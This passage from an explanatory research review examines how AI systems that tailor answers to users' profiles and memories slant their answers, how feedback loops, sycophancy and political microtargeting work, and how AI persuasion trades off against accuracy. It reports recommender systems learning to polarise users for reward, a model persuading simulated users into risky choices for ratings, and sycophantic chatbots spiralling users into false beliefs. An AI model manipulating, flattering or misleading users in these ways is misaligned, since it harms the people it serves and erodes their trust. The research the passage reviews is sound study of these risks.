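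Ana and Ben's question is more open to interpretation than a math problem but less so than an evaluation of Hegel. The crash figures are facts, and a good model would probably report them correctly even with a user profile. Deciding what they imply about the cameras takes judgment, and the profile could influence which figure comes first, whether the answer mentions the other roads, and how confident the conclusion sounds. Tests that use only questions with one right answer would miss almost all of this influence.

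### What the tested remedies achieved

Bensal and colleagues, who changed what the memory system stores, had the most success. They tried three modifications of Mem0, the system whose notes did the most damage. The first added a warning to the prompt that memories may reflect opinions or misconceptions, and told the model to judge as a neutral observer. The second made the system take notes on the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. The third replaced the notes with a short prose summary of the conversation. The table's last column gives accuracy on a separate test of how well the system remembers facts from long dialogues.

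| | Moral answers reversed | Science answers reversed | Accuracy on memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes on the assistant's replies too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries removed more than two thirds of the moral errors without making the system more forgetful. So much of the harm comes from the way current products take notes, and users could avoid it while keeping most of the benefits of memory. But neither of the two better methods is ready for use. The notes on the assistant's replies often recorded its corrections as the user's own opinions, which made users seem to contradict themselves. The summaries had no way to replace old information with new, so if a user changed their mind, both views would stay in the profile.

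Remedies applied after the system retrieves its memories helped less. Hu and colleagues tried five. Some ask the model to judge whether each memory is relevant, and others condense the memories before the model reads them. The remedies that raised the benchmark score most, by up to 20%, often made the assistant worse at using memories it needed, by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved this ability raised the score by at most 6.7%. Even the best combinations scored far below the same model without memory. This makes sense if part of the damage happens earlier, because a later check can't restore a correction that the system never stored.

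Wang and colleagues asked five models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the user's profile and memories. This mostly stopped the models from bringing up irrelevant personal details. On a scale where 100 means no such details, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 15.6 to 91.0. Neutrality scores recovered less, to between 21 and 56. Haiku regained most of the neutrality it had lost, but the other four models regained less than half.

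A remedy that removes mentions of the user's details but leaves some of the slant could make tailoring harder to notice. In one answer about Hegel, GPT-5.4 wrote "From your stated preference" before complaining that he turns insight into fog, so the reader knew whose opinion was shaping the answer. The tailoring was less obvious in other models. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini's neutrality score fell from 99.5 to 64.6, yet a judge model could trace the slant to specific details about the user in only about 2% of its answers. Without an opening such as "since you dislike speed cameras", Ben has no reason to discount an answer that leans his way.

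## How tailored systems and their users change each other

The memory experiments treated users' opinions as fixed and looked only at the assistant's next answer. In practice, answers and opinions may influence each other in a feedback loop. When Ben reads an answer that favors his view, his opinion may shift a little, and his next question or rating then reflects the shift. That reaction enters his chat history, his profile or the developer's training data, and the assistant may tailor its next answer to his new opinion.

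### When a small bias grows

On the scale from the newspaper model, the evidence on speed cameras is at 0.4 and the fiercest opponents' beliefs are at −1. Suppose Ben's belief starts at 0.2 and moves halfway toward each answer he reads.

In that model, if a user dislikes slant and contradiction equally, the answer that pleases him most lies halfway between his belief and the evidence. His distance from the evidence then shrinks by a quarter with each answer, so slant alone doesn't create a runaway loop.

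Ben's bias grows only if the answers are more extreme than what he already believes. Perhaps slightly bolder versions of his opinion get more thumbs-ups, so each answer is 20% further from the evidence than he is. The first answer is at a distance of 0.24, and he moves from 0.2 to 0.22. The next is at 0.264, and he moves to 0.242. His distance from the evidence grows by 10% with every answer.

Suppose that between answers Ben also talks to Ana or reads the crash figures, which moves him 15% of the way back toward the evidence. Each round then multiplies his distance from the evidence by 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935, so it shrinks.

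| Ben's distance from the evidence | At the start | After 5 answers | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers halfway between his view and the evidence | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Answers 20% beyond his view | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1.35 |
| The same, with outside information | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In the second row, twenty answers make a mild skeptic almost as hostile to cameras as anyone in town. Outside information stops this shift if it moves him back by more than one eleventh (about 9%) each round, and only slows it if it moves him back by less.

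A shared message can also create a loop. If the town's website publishes a text 20% further from the evidence than the average resident, and everybody moves halfway toward it, the average error grows by the same 10%. But the differences between residents halve each round because everyone moves toward the same text. With private answers, those differences grow along with the average error. In a divided town whose average view is nearly right, a shared loop has little average error to amplify, while private loops can drive Ana and Ben apart. If the whole town shares a mistake, both kinds of loop make it worse.

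### Systems that gain by changing their users

Before chatbots were common, researchers worried about such loops mainly in recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for each user. Their main theoretical result is that a system rewarded over a long period can get more reward by changing what people like.

Suppose a feed makes 30 recommendations to a left-wing user who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, but who would click on 60% of left-wing articles after being annoyed by seven right-wing ones. Showing those seven first loses 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks, but the remaining 23 recommendations gain 23 × 0.2 = 4.6. A system would therefore show them if it were rewarded for total clicks, but not if it were rewarded only for the next click.

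*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a similar case with five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 recommendations. It assumed that content from the opposing side makes people more loyal to their own. The system first tested what a user liked, then mostly recommended the opposing side's articles, even though the user was unlikely to click on them. In the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side. It did not do this to the centrist, whom it had no way to polarize.

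The manipulation was hardly necessary, since a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most-clicked one earned a similar reward. Yet the learning system came to polarize its users each time the researchers retrained it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that rewarding a system only for the next click may not keep it from changing its users. They used a method that trains several copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Even if no copy looks ahead, the replacement step can favor copies that have made their own users easier to predict. In a simulated news site, where seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, this method predicted clicks more accurately but also changed users' interests faster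 and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Rotating the copies among different groups of users, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, worked in simpler tests but not on the news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed measuring the influence before release. Their measure compares how much users enjoy the recommended items with how much they would have enjoyed the same items if their tastes had developed without the recommender:

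$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the item chosen at time $t$, $u_t$ describes the user's actual tastes, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ describes the tastes they would have had without a recommender. Random recommendations can stand in for having no recommender. A large $D$ means the system is satisfying tastes it helped to create. In simulation, the long-term system scored 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one penalized for shifting tastes. But the penalty also discourages good changes, such as a new interest the user is glad to have found.

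Later theory has not resolved this difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can change people's preferences. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. If an assistant turns Ben into an opponent of all traffic rules, it isn't obvious whether his old preferences or his new ones should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, measured against a baseline that depends on culture and the person's stage of life.

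Carroll also worked on the experiment with gameable users, in which a language model learned to persuade undecided users to make risky choices because those who did gave higher ratings. So the theoretical incentive can affect assistants as well as feeds, at least when the users are simulated.

### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Experiments with real users have mostly found small effects on beliefs. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 consenting users during the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, some of them were shown fewer posts from friends, pages and groups on their own side of politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

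The treated users saw less content that was uncivil or came from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. But none of eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably, and the study ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users partly offset the change by engaging at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw.

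In a related experiment, researchers replaced the Facebook and Instagram algorithms with feeds that showed the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, people spent substantially less time on the platforms but saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change either.

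Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

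Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching it off had no comparable effect. People who had tried the algorithm followed a larger number of conservative activists and kept following them. Even in chronological order, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

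These results show part of the loop, since the algorithm changed whom people followed, and their new choices changed what they saw. The algorithm gave more conservative content to Democrats as well as other users, Democrats' views hardly changed, and hostility between the parties did not increase, so the loop did not push everyone further toward their own side. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who hadn't.

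The YouTube experiments were much shorter. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site and ran four studies on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 participants. In the main design, people chose about five videos in a session of 15 to 30 minutes. After each video, the slanted version offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, and the balanced version offered two of each. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but barely changed their attitudes. A separate study in which the videos became steadily more extreme gave much the same result.

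### Why the effects were small, and what the studies could miss

One reason is that politics is a small part of most feeds. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. If these posts changed in proportion to the rest, the three-month intervention replaced like-minded political content in only about 1% of the feed. A change that small is unlikely to shift opinions, even if the feed is persuasive. Users also had television, friends and other websites, which could provide the outside information that stops a feedback loop.

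The studies that switched an algorithm off were also limited because doing so may not reverse its earlier effects. In the worked example, ending the slanted answers after twenty rounds would stop Ben's bias from growing but would not by itself move him back. Likewise, people who had used Facebook for years entered the experiment with whatever opinions, friends and habits the algorithm had already encouraged. A null result after three months without it is therefore compatible with either a strong earlier effect or no effect at all.

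The YouTube sessions had the opposite problem, because four rounds of 10% growth would move Ben's distance only from 0.2 to 0.29, which a survey could easily miss. Liu and colleagues say their design can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, susceptible groups. The size of the effect also matters, because the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X was about 0.12 standard deviations, right at the limit of what the large Facebook study could exclude.

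Some political attitudes may also be easier to change than others. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down in X users' feeds, which did change how users felt about the other party. The sample was 1,256 American users, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The intervention targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, which probably made an effect easier to detect than in the broader feed experiments.

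A system that learns from users' clicks can strengthen a habit they would rather not have, without changing what they believe. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that ranking posts by engagement on Twitter (now X) amplified hostile political posts that users did not say they preferred.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes such a loop in a large randomized field experiment. A platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. Its recommender learned from users' reactions to the campaign and changed what it showed them, which increased engagement even after the campaign ended. This is stronger evidence than any of the political opinion studies provide that reactions become data and change later recommendations, but it concerns how much people use a platform, not what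 they believe.

### How agreement can persuade a careful reasoner

In the worked example, Ben's view became more extreme because the assistant's answers did. This can also happen when the answers never go further than his own view, if he treats each one that agrees with him as new evidence.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model this with a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. An ideal Bayesian is someone who updates every belief by exactly the amount that the evidence justifies. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts at 50%. Each round goes as follows:

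1. She voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. She updates her belief as though the reply were impartial.

Each fact multiplies or divides the simulated user's odds on a claim by 1.5, so twelve more facts for the claim than against it raise her confidence from 50% to 99%. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted those in which she became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. The rate was significantly higher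 than with an impartial chatbot even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic.

Forbidding invention helped but did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which true fact to mention. A short calculation from the paper's assumptions shows why. Let $q$ be the user's confidence in the falsehood. If she voices it, an always-sycophantic chatbot can find a true fact that supports it unless both facts point to the truth, so it succeeds 64% of the time. If she voices the truth, it has to report a misleading fact only when both are misleading, or 16% of the time. The chance that the next fact supports the falsehood is therefore

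$$0.64\,q + 0.16\,(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.48\,q,$$

which is more than one half once $q$ exceeds about 71%. Beyond that point, true facts tend to push her further from the truth. Below it, they tend to bring her back. The same calculation for less sycophantic chatbots gives these tipping points:

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
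| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real AI models are sycophantic 50 to 70% of the time. Under their model's assumptions, a rule against false statements would therefore protect a user with mild doubts much better than one who is already fairly sure.

Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, because she could then estimate how often it was and discount its replies. A sycophantic chatbot that used only true facts was harder to detect than one that constantly invented support, and it misled informed users more often.

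The model leaves out the user's other sources of information and treats every reply as new evidence, although a real chatbot may repeat itself. Both choices make spirals more likely in the model. But some people do lose their other sources, such as Eugene Torres, an accountant described in the paper, who came to believe that he lived in a false universe and then cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Sharing the conversation with other people might prevent such a spiral even if the chatbot were just as sycophantic, because no single fact could support both Ana and Ben if they voiced opposite opinions.

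### Repeated conversations with real people

Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that a single conversation can change beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, summarize one of that study's findings as a shift toward more extreme political views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also found, in the 557-participant number-rule experiment described earlier, that an ordinary GPT model made people more confident over three rounds.

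Ibrahim and colleagues ran the more informative test of a feedback loop, which lasted three weeks. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed a personal topic with it every other day. If agreement reinforced itself, people with the sycophantic assistant should have become steadily more certain of their views.

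Participants' certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. They were also no less intellectually humble. Some of the larger effect that Cheng and colleagues found in conversations about personal conflicts may therefore have come from their comparison assistant's criticism rather than from the flattery.

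The three-week study doesn't rule out a loop, though. The assistants kept no memory between conversations, so they couldn't build on what a user had said before. Participants also chose from 16 topics, such as relationships, careers and personal habits, and many probably didn't keep returning to one belief, so the study tested the effects of repeated agreement in general more than those of repeated agreement about the same thing.

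Participants did feel increasingly understood by the assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. By the end, those using the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real conversations (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent no less time with other people.

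In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant felt less need to discuss the problem further. They also expected that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them. Both effects were small, but they could matter for feedback loops because friends and family supply much of the outside information that stops them. If Ben feels he has already talked enough about speed cameras, he has less reason to raise them with Ana.

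### How a private chat differs from a feed

*When the Loop Closes* (2026) distinguishes selecting information from elaborating the user's own view. A feed can show Ben only posts that somebody has already written, usually for many readers, whereas an assistant can write as many versions of his own opinion as he asks for. The distinction is sound, but the paper's evidence appears to come from a single case, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

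The assistant also doesn't need clicks to learn Ben's opinion, because he states it in words. The loop can therefore begin with his first message and run within one conversation, before any profiling or retraining. Ratings and profiles can then carry it into later conversations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how one collective echo chamber, in which a model learns from its users and influences them in turn, can give way to a small echo chamber for each user.

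People can also object to a post. On X, the posts the algorithm selected averaged 722 comments, and at least some of the commenters presumably disagreed. Gauthier and colleagues could collect posts from hundreds of participants and label their politics. To detect slant in Ben's private answers, a researcher would need his transcripts and a good idea of what a fair answer to each question would be.

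Users can defend themselves to some extent. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Ignoring a video is easy enough, but it is harder for Ben to ignore an answer that he asked for and that seems fair to him. But he can ask an assistant for the best case against his own view, which a feed doesn't let him do, and a good answer would serve the same purpose as outside information.

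Private answers can therefore pull people toward the evidence or away from it, depending on whether the answers fall between the evidence and the user's view or are further from the evidence than that view, and on how much weight the user gives to agreement. Nobody seems to have measured this by tracking one factual belief through weeks of conversations with memory switched on.

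## Political messages tailored to small groups

In 1960, John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign used African American churches to hand out two million pamphlets about his support for civil rights. In 2004, George W. Bush's campaign used direct mail to tell evangelical Christians about his opposition to gay marriage. Each message went mainly to people who were likely to welcome it. Campaigns now use far more data to send different messages to small groups of voters, a practice called microtargeting. Politics therefore offers decades of examples of speakers who could address one group without the others hearing.

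### What a candidate gains by separating voters

Both examples come from *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova 2024), which uses a simple model to show when such separation wins votes. The model is easy to apply to the speed-camera town.

Suppose a challenger for mayor plans to change the number of cameras by a fraction $x$, from −1 (removing them all) to 1 (doubling them). He knows $x$, but voters consider every value equally likely. The sitting mayor would change nothing. Ben's side ideally wants 20% fewer cameras and Ana's side 40% more, and the challenger needs the votes of both. He may describe his plan as a range, but the range has to contain the true figure, because voters can verify whether it does.

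A voter whose ideal change is $v$ dislikes any other change by the squared distance, $(x-v)^2$. Compared with keeping the mayor, the voter's expected gain from the challenger is

$$2v\,\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

The second term can only reduce the gain, so the gain is positive only if $v$ and $\mathbb{E}[x]$ have the same sign. Ben's side therefore supports the challenger only if it expects fewer cameras, and Ana's only if it expects more. If everyone hears the same statement and so expects the same change, he can't win over both sides.

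Private messages give him a chance of winning. He tells Ben's side that the change will be between −40% and +20%, and Ana's side that it will be between −40% and +80%, making each statement only when it is true. These ranges average −10% and +20%, each just high enough to win that side's vote. Both statements are true when the change is between −40% and +20%, so his chance of winning rises from zero to 30%.

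Say he intends to add 10% more cameras. Ben has heard nothing false, yet he votes for a man who will do the opposite of what he wants. If the plan is a 10% cut, the same thing happens to Ana. These voters know how the challenger chooses his ranges, but each side judges him only by the message it received. His chances rise to 34% if Ana's side becomes more extreme and wants 50% more cameras, because voters who are unhappier with the present situation need less convincing.

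Titova finds that private ads help only when winning requires the votes of people who want opposite things. If Ana's side were a majority, the challenger could promise more cameras in public and do just as well. Similarly, in the town's vote on the assistant's answer, pandering to one camp could win in public too once that camp was large enough.

The result also depends on the challenger's statements being verifiable. If he could claim anything, his chances would be best if he campaigned publicly, as one would expect from Farrell and Gibbons's mutual discipline. Private messages work for him because voters can trust that each one is true, even if it is incomplete. A ban on false statements would therefore not prevent this tactic.

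An assistant has an easier task than the challenger, who must win over both camps at once and then carry out a single plan. Ben will notice when the new cameras go up. An assistant can earn Ben's approval regardless of what Ana thinks, and later events may never contradict what it told him about the crash figures.

### When the message reaches the wrong voter

Private messages sometimes reach people outside the intended group. Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, measured how much support candidates lose when this happens. In October 2010, 2,500 Americans read about a fictional congressional candidate named Williams. The researchers randomly varied his party and the group he promised to "work hard on behalf of" (the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives). Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

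The promise to the middle class earned ratings near the middle of the scale. Most promises to narrower groups earned about 30, whichever party Williams belonged to. The exception was the promise to religious conservatives, which earned 40.5 for a Republican and 23.4 for a Democrat.

Outsiders disliked these promises, and the targeted groups mostly did not rate Williams higher for making them. Latinos and union members rated him about as highly when he promised to help the middle class as when he promised to help their own group, although each group made up only about 7% of the sample, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Only born-again Christians clearly responded, rating a Republican Williams more than 20 points higher when he promised to work for religious conservatives.

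The published version, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), drew on several experiments and reached a similar conclusion. Voters rarely preferred targeted appeals to general ones, and people who received an appeal meant for somebody else penalized the candidate enough to erase the gains from targeting. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, non-Latinos who saw the message for Latinos rated the candidate about 25 points lower than those who saw the general message.

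How much this penalty matters depends on how accurately a campaign can aim. Suppose a targeted appeal gains $G$ points among members of the group and loses $L$ points among everyone else, and a share $a$ of the people who receive it are members. It beats the general message only if

$$aG > (1-a)L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Hersh estimates that a quarter of the people whom campaigns target as Latino do not identify that way, so $a = 0.75$. If the appeal loses 25 points among those mistargeted people ($L = 25$), it has to gain more than 8 points among Latinos to be worth sending. In the experiments, it gained roughly nothing among Latinos.

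The Republican appeal to religious conservatives is the one case here in which a message that would lose support if broadcast could gain support through a private channel. The regression in the 2011 paper implies that the appeal raises support by about 23 points among born-again Christians and lowers it by about 30 among others, so it raises average support only if more than about 57% of recipients are born-again Christians. They made up 32% of the sample, so broadcasting the appeal to everybody would lower average support by about 13 points.

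Campaigns often target voters badly because they rely on inaccurate databases. When Hersh looked himself up in one, he was listed as an unmarried Protestant, though he is married and Jewish. An assistant that has read a user's words for months should make fewer such mistakes. It also has less need to reveal that it is tailoring its message. In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, a review of the field, Druckman (2023) points out that a message can suit a group without mentioning it, which lowers the risk of a backlash. Outsiders who hear "I'll work for Latinos" can tell that it wasn't meant for them, but they couldn't tell that from "Crashes fell almost as much on roads with no cameras", even if the assistant chose that fact for Ben.

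These experiments measure approval, so they are directly relevant to premises 2 and 4. They don't measure truthfulness, because a promise to work hard for unions may be sincere.

### Opposite ads about Kamala Harris

A clearer case of contradictory messages comes from the 2024 US presidential election. In September, Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris' Israel record* (2024) described Future Coalition PAC, a new super PAC with ties to Republicans. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The group was telling Arab and Muslim communities in Michigan that Vice President Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, firmly supported Israel, while telling voters in parts of Pennsylvania with many Jewish voters that she was hostile to it.

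The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* transcribed some of the ads. A Michigan ad said of Harris, "We can trust she will always support Israel," while a Pennsylvania ad asked why she had supported "denying Israel the weapons needed to defeat the Hamas terrorists". These can't both be fair summaries of her record.

Reporters could document the campaign because social media companies publish data about political ads. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk-Funded PAC Chases Jewish and Muslim Votes With Conflicting Messaging* relied on disclosures by Meta and Snapchat. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* used Snapchat's data to show that the group had selected its audiences by ZIP code. Citing campaign finance records, The Hill reports that all the group's money came from a single \$3 million donation by Building America's Future,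 which does not have to name its donors. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Elon Musk was one of them.

Despite the publicity and criticism from both parties, the group launched a new set of ads with the same contradiction in October, according to Jewish Insider's *Future Coalition PAC continues to air inflammatory ads targeting Harris' Israel record* (2024). Mutual discipline works only on a speaker who has approval to lose, and a new organization with one donor and no candidate of its own on the ballot has little. Many of the voters who saw the ads may also never have read the reporting. An archive lets anyone compare messages, but it restrains a speaker only if someone makes the comparison and the speaker cares about the result.

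The ads are also an imperfect parallel to a flattering assistant. They told each group something it would dislike to reduce approval of someone else. They show what a speaker can do with separate audiences, but not that people reward agreement.

The group's funder later ran a cruder, public campaign. PolitiFact's *Fact-checking Progress 2028* describes ads that led to a website anyone could open, made to look like part of Harris's campaign but with policies that did not match her agenda. Campaigns can evidently spread blatant falsehoods in public, although contradictory messages work better when each audience sees only its own.

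### Are targeted ads less truthful?

One notorious campaign is too little evidence to judge whether targeted ads mislead people more often than broadcast ads do, and nobody seems to have checked the accuracy of a large sample of both.

The studies closest to this question compared the topics of messages. Hersh and Schaffner summarize research by Hillygus and Shields, who collected campaign mail from a random sample of Americans and found that it covered divisive social issues more than television ads did. Another study found that mail designed for Hispanic voters was more likely to focus on social welfare and much more likely to picture Latinos. Such choices create slant only if they give voters a wrong idea of what the candidate would do. A candidate who talks to nurses about hospitals and to farmers about irrigation may inform both groups better than a single speech would.

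Until recently, researchers had little access to targeted political messages. Campaigns don't publish their mail, and researchers who obtained it usually couldn't tell who had received it. Ad archives should make a proper test possible, since a researcher could collect every ad from one sponsor, check the claims and see whether accuracy falls as the audience gets narrower.

European law now requires more of this information. Under a regulation that has applied in full since October 10, 2025, political ads must carry a clear label and state who paid for them, what they cost and whether the advertiser used targeting, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising*, advertisers may not target people using sensitive data such as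 ethnicity or political opinions, or using any data about minors. They need explicit consent to use other personal data.

None of these duties requires an ad to be accurate. They also might not have prevented the Harris ads, since a ZIP code is not data about anyone's religion. An assistant's ordinary answer to Ben presumably isn't a political ad, because no sponsor has paid for it. A chatbot company could therefore give each user a different account of an election without any of the answers appearing in a public archive.

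### What tailoring adds to persuasion

Public concern about microtargeting grew after 2016, when the firm Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using Facebook data to target political ads. Research since then has mostly found that tailoring makes messages only slightly more persuasive.

Tappin and colleagues reported one of the larger advantages of targeting in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or read only basic information. The researchers used the results to predict which ad would work best on which people. They then showed each of over 5,000 new participants either the ad predicted for them, the best single ad overall, a random ad or no ad. Targeting by one trait, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone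 the best single ad. Targeting by up to four traits was no more effective than targeting by one. Druckman reports that targeting had no advantage over the best single ad in a second experiment, where the ads covered several issues at once.

Detailed profiles may add less than people fear because, as in the newspaper model, tailoring a message to a rough guess about someone already achieves most of the effect.

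Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a stock of ads. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages in favor of fixed positions on four issues. Some messages used up to nine facts about the reader, some used false ones, and some were general.

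| Message | Average change in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader's real traits | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong traits | 3.12 |
| Best general message | 6.20 |

The general message did at least as well as the accurately tailored one, and the difference between them could be due to chance. It did significantly better than the wrongly tailored one, so poor tailoring did harm here too. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no clear difference. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics that this doesn't prove personalization can't work, since they had tested one model with one method.

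Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for customized messages over a single general one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. But Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a small benefit from matching ads to readers' personalities in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. They estimate that going from a typical match to a perfect one would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that showing readers a pop-up warning with tailored ads didn't remove this kind of advantage in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

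The positive estimate is based on how persuasive readers said the ads were, not on whether the ads changed their opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes, citing experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change what they donated. Readers' ratings of ads are closer to approval, so tailoring may raise approval more reliably than it changes minds, though a few studies with different methods can't establish that.

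### Optimizing for persuasion and losing accuracy

The largest study of AI persuasion also measured truthfulness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to move participants toward an assigned position, and the researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group. They also used an AI fact-checker to assess 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

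Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and none of the methods tested added more than 1 point. One method gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others trained the model on this information along with facts such as age, gender and party.

Other changes had larger effects. One was an "information" prompt to focus on facts and evidence. Another was a reward model that the team trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the assistant wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

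| Change | Persuasion (percentage points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt | +2.29 | −16, for the newer GPT-4o |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | no clear change | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | no clear change | −2.5 |

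With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. When the team combined the most persuasive settings, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

People responded to the quantity of facts, and lying itself doesn't seem to have persuaded them. A model instructed to fabricate was no more persuasive than one told to use real information, and once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, more false claims did not mean more persuasion. But models that produced many facts got more of them wrong. In El and Zou's sales pitches, falsehood and success were also only loosely linked. Training can reduce truthfulness even when the audience doesn't reward any particular falsehood.

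But the link between information and persuasion varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same information prompt in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but slightly increased the effect of three other models. Their chatbots were also more persuasive than real campaign ads. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, conversations raised support by 20 points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5.

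Hackenburg and colleagues' findings count against the conclusion of the argument about private audiences. The information prompt was the same for every user, and the reward model used in the table learned from pooled conversations. Both reduced accuracy, though neither required information about the individual user. Personalization, the supposed cause of the damage, barely increased persuasion. If approval works like persuasion, a company should worry more about how hard it optimizes than about whether it optimizes for individuals or for everyone.

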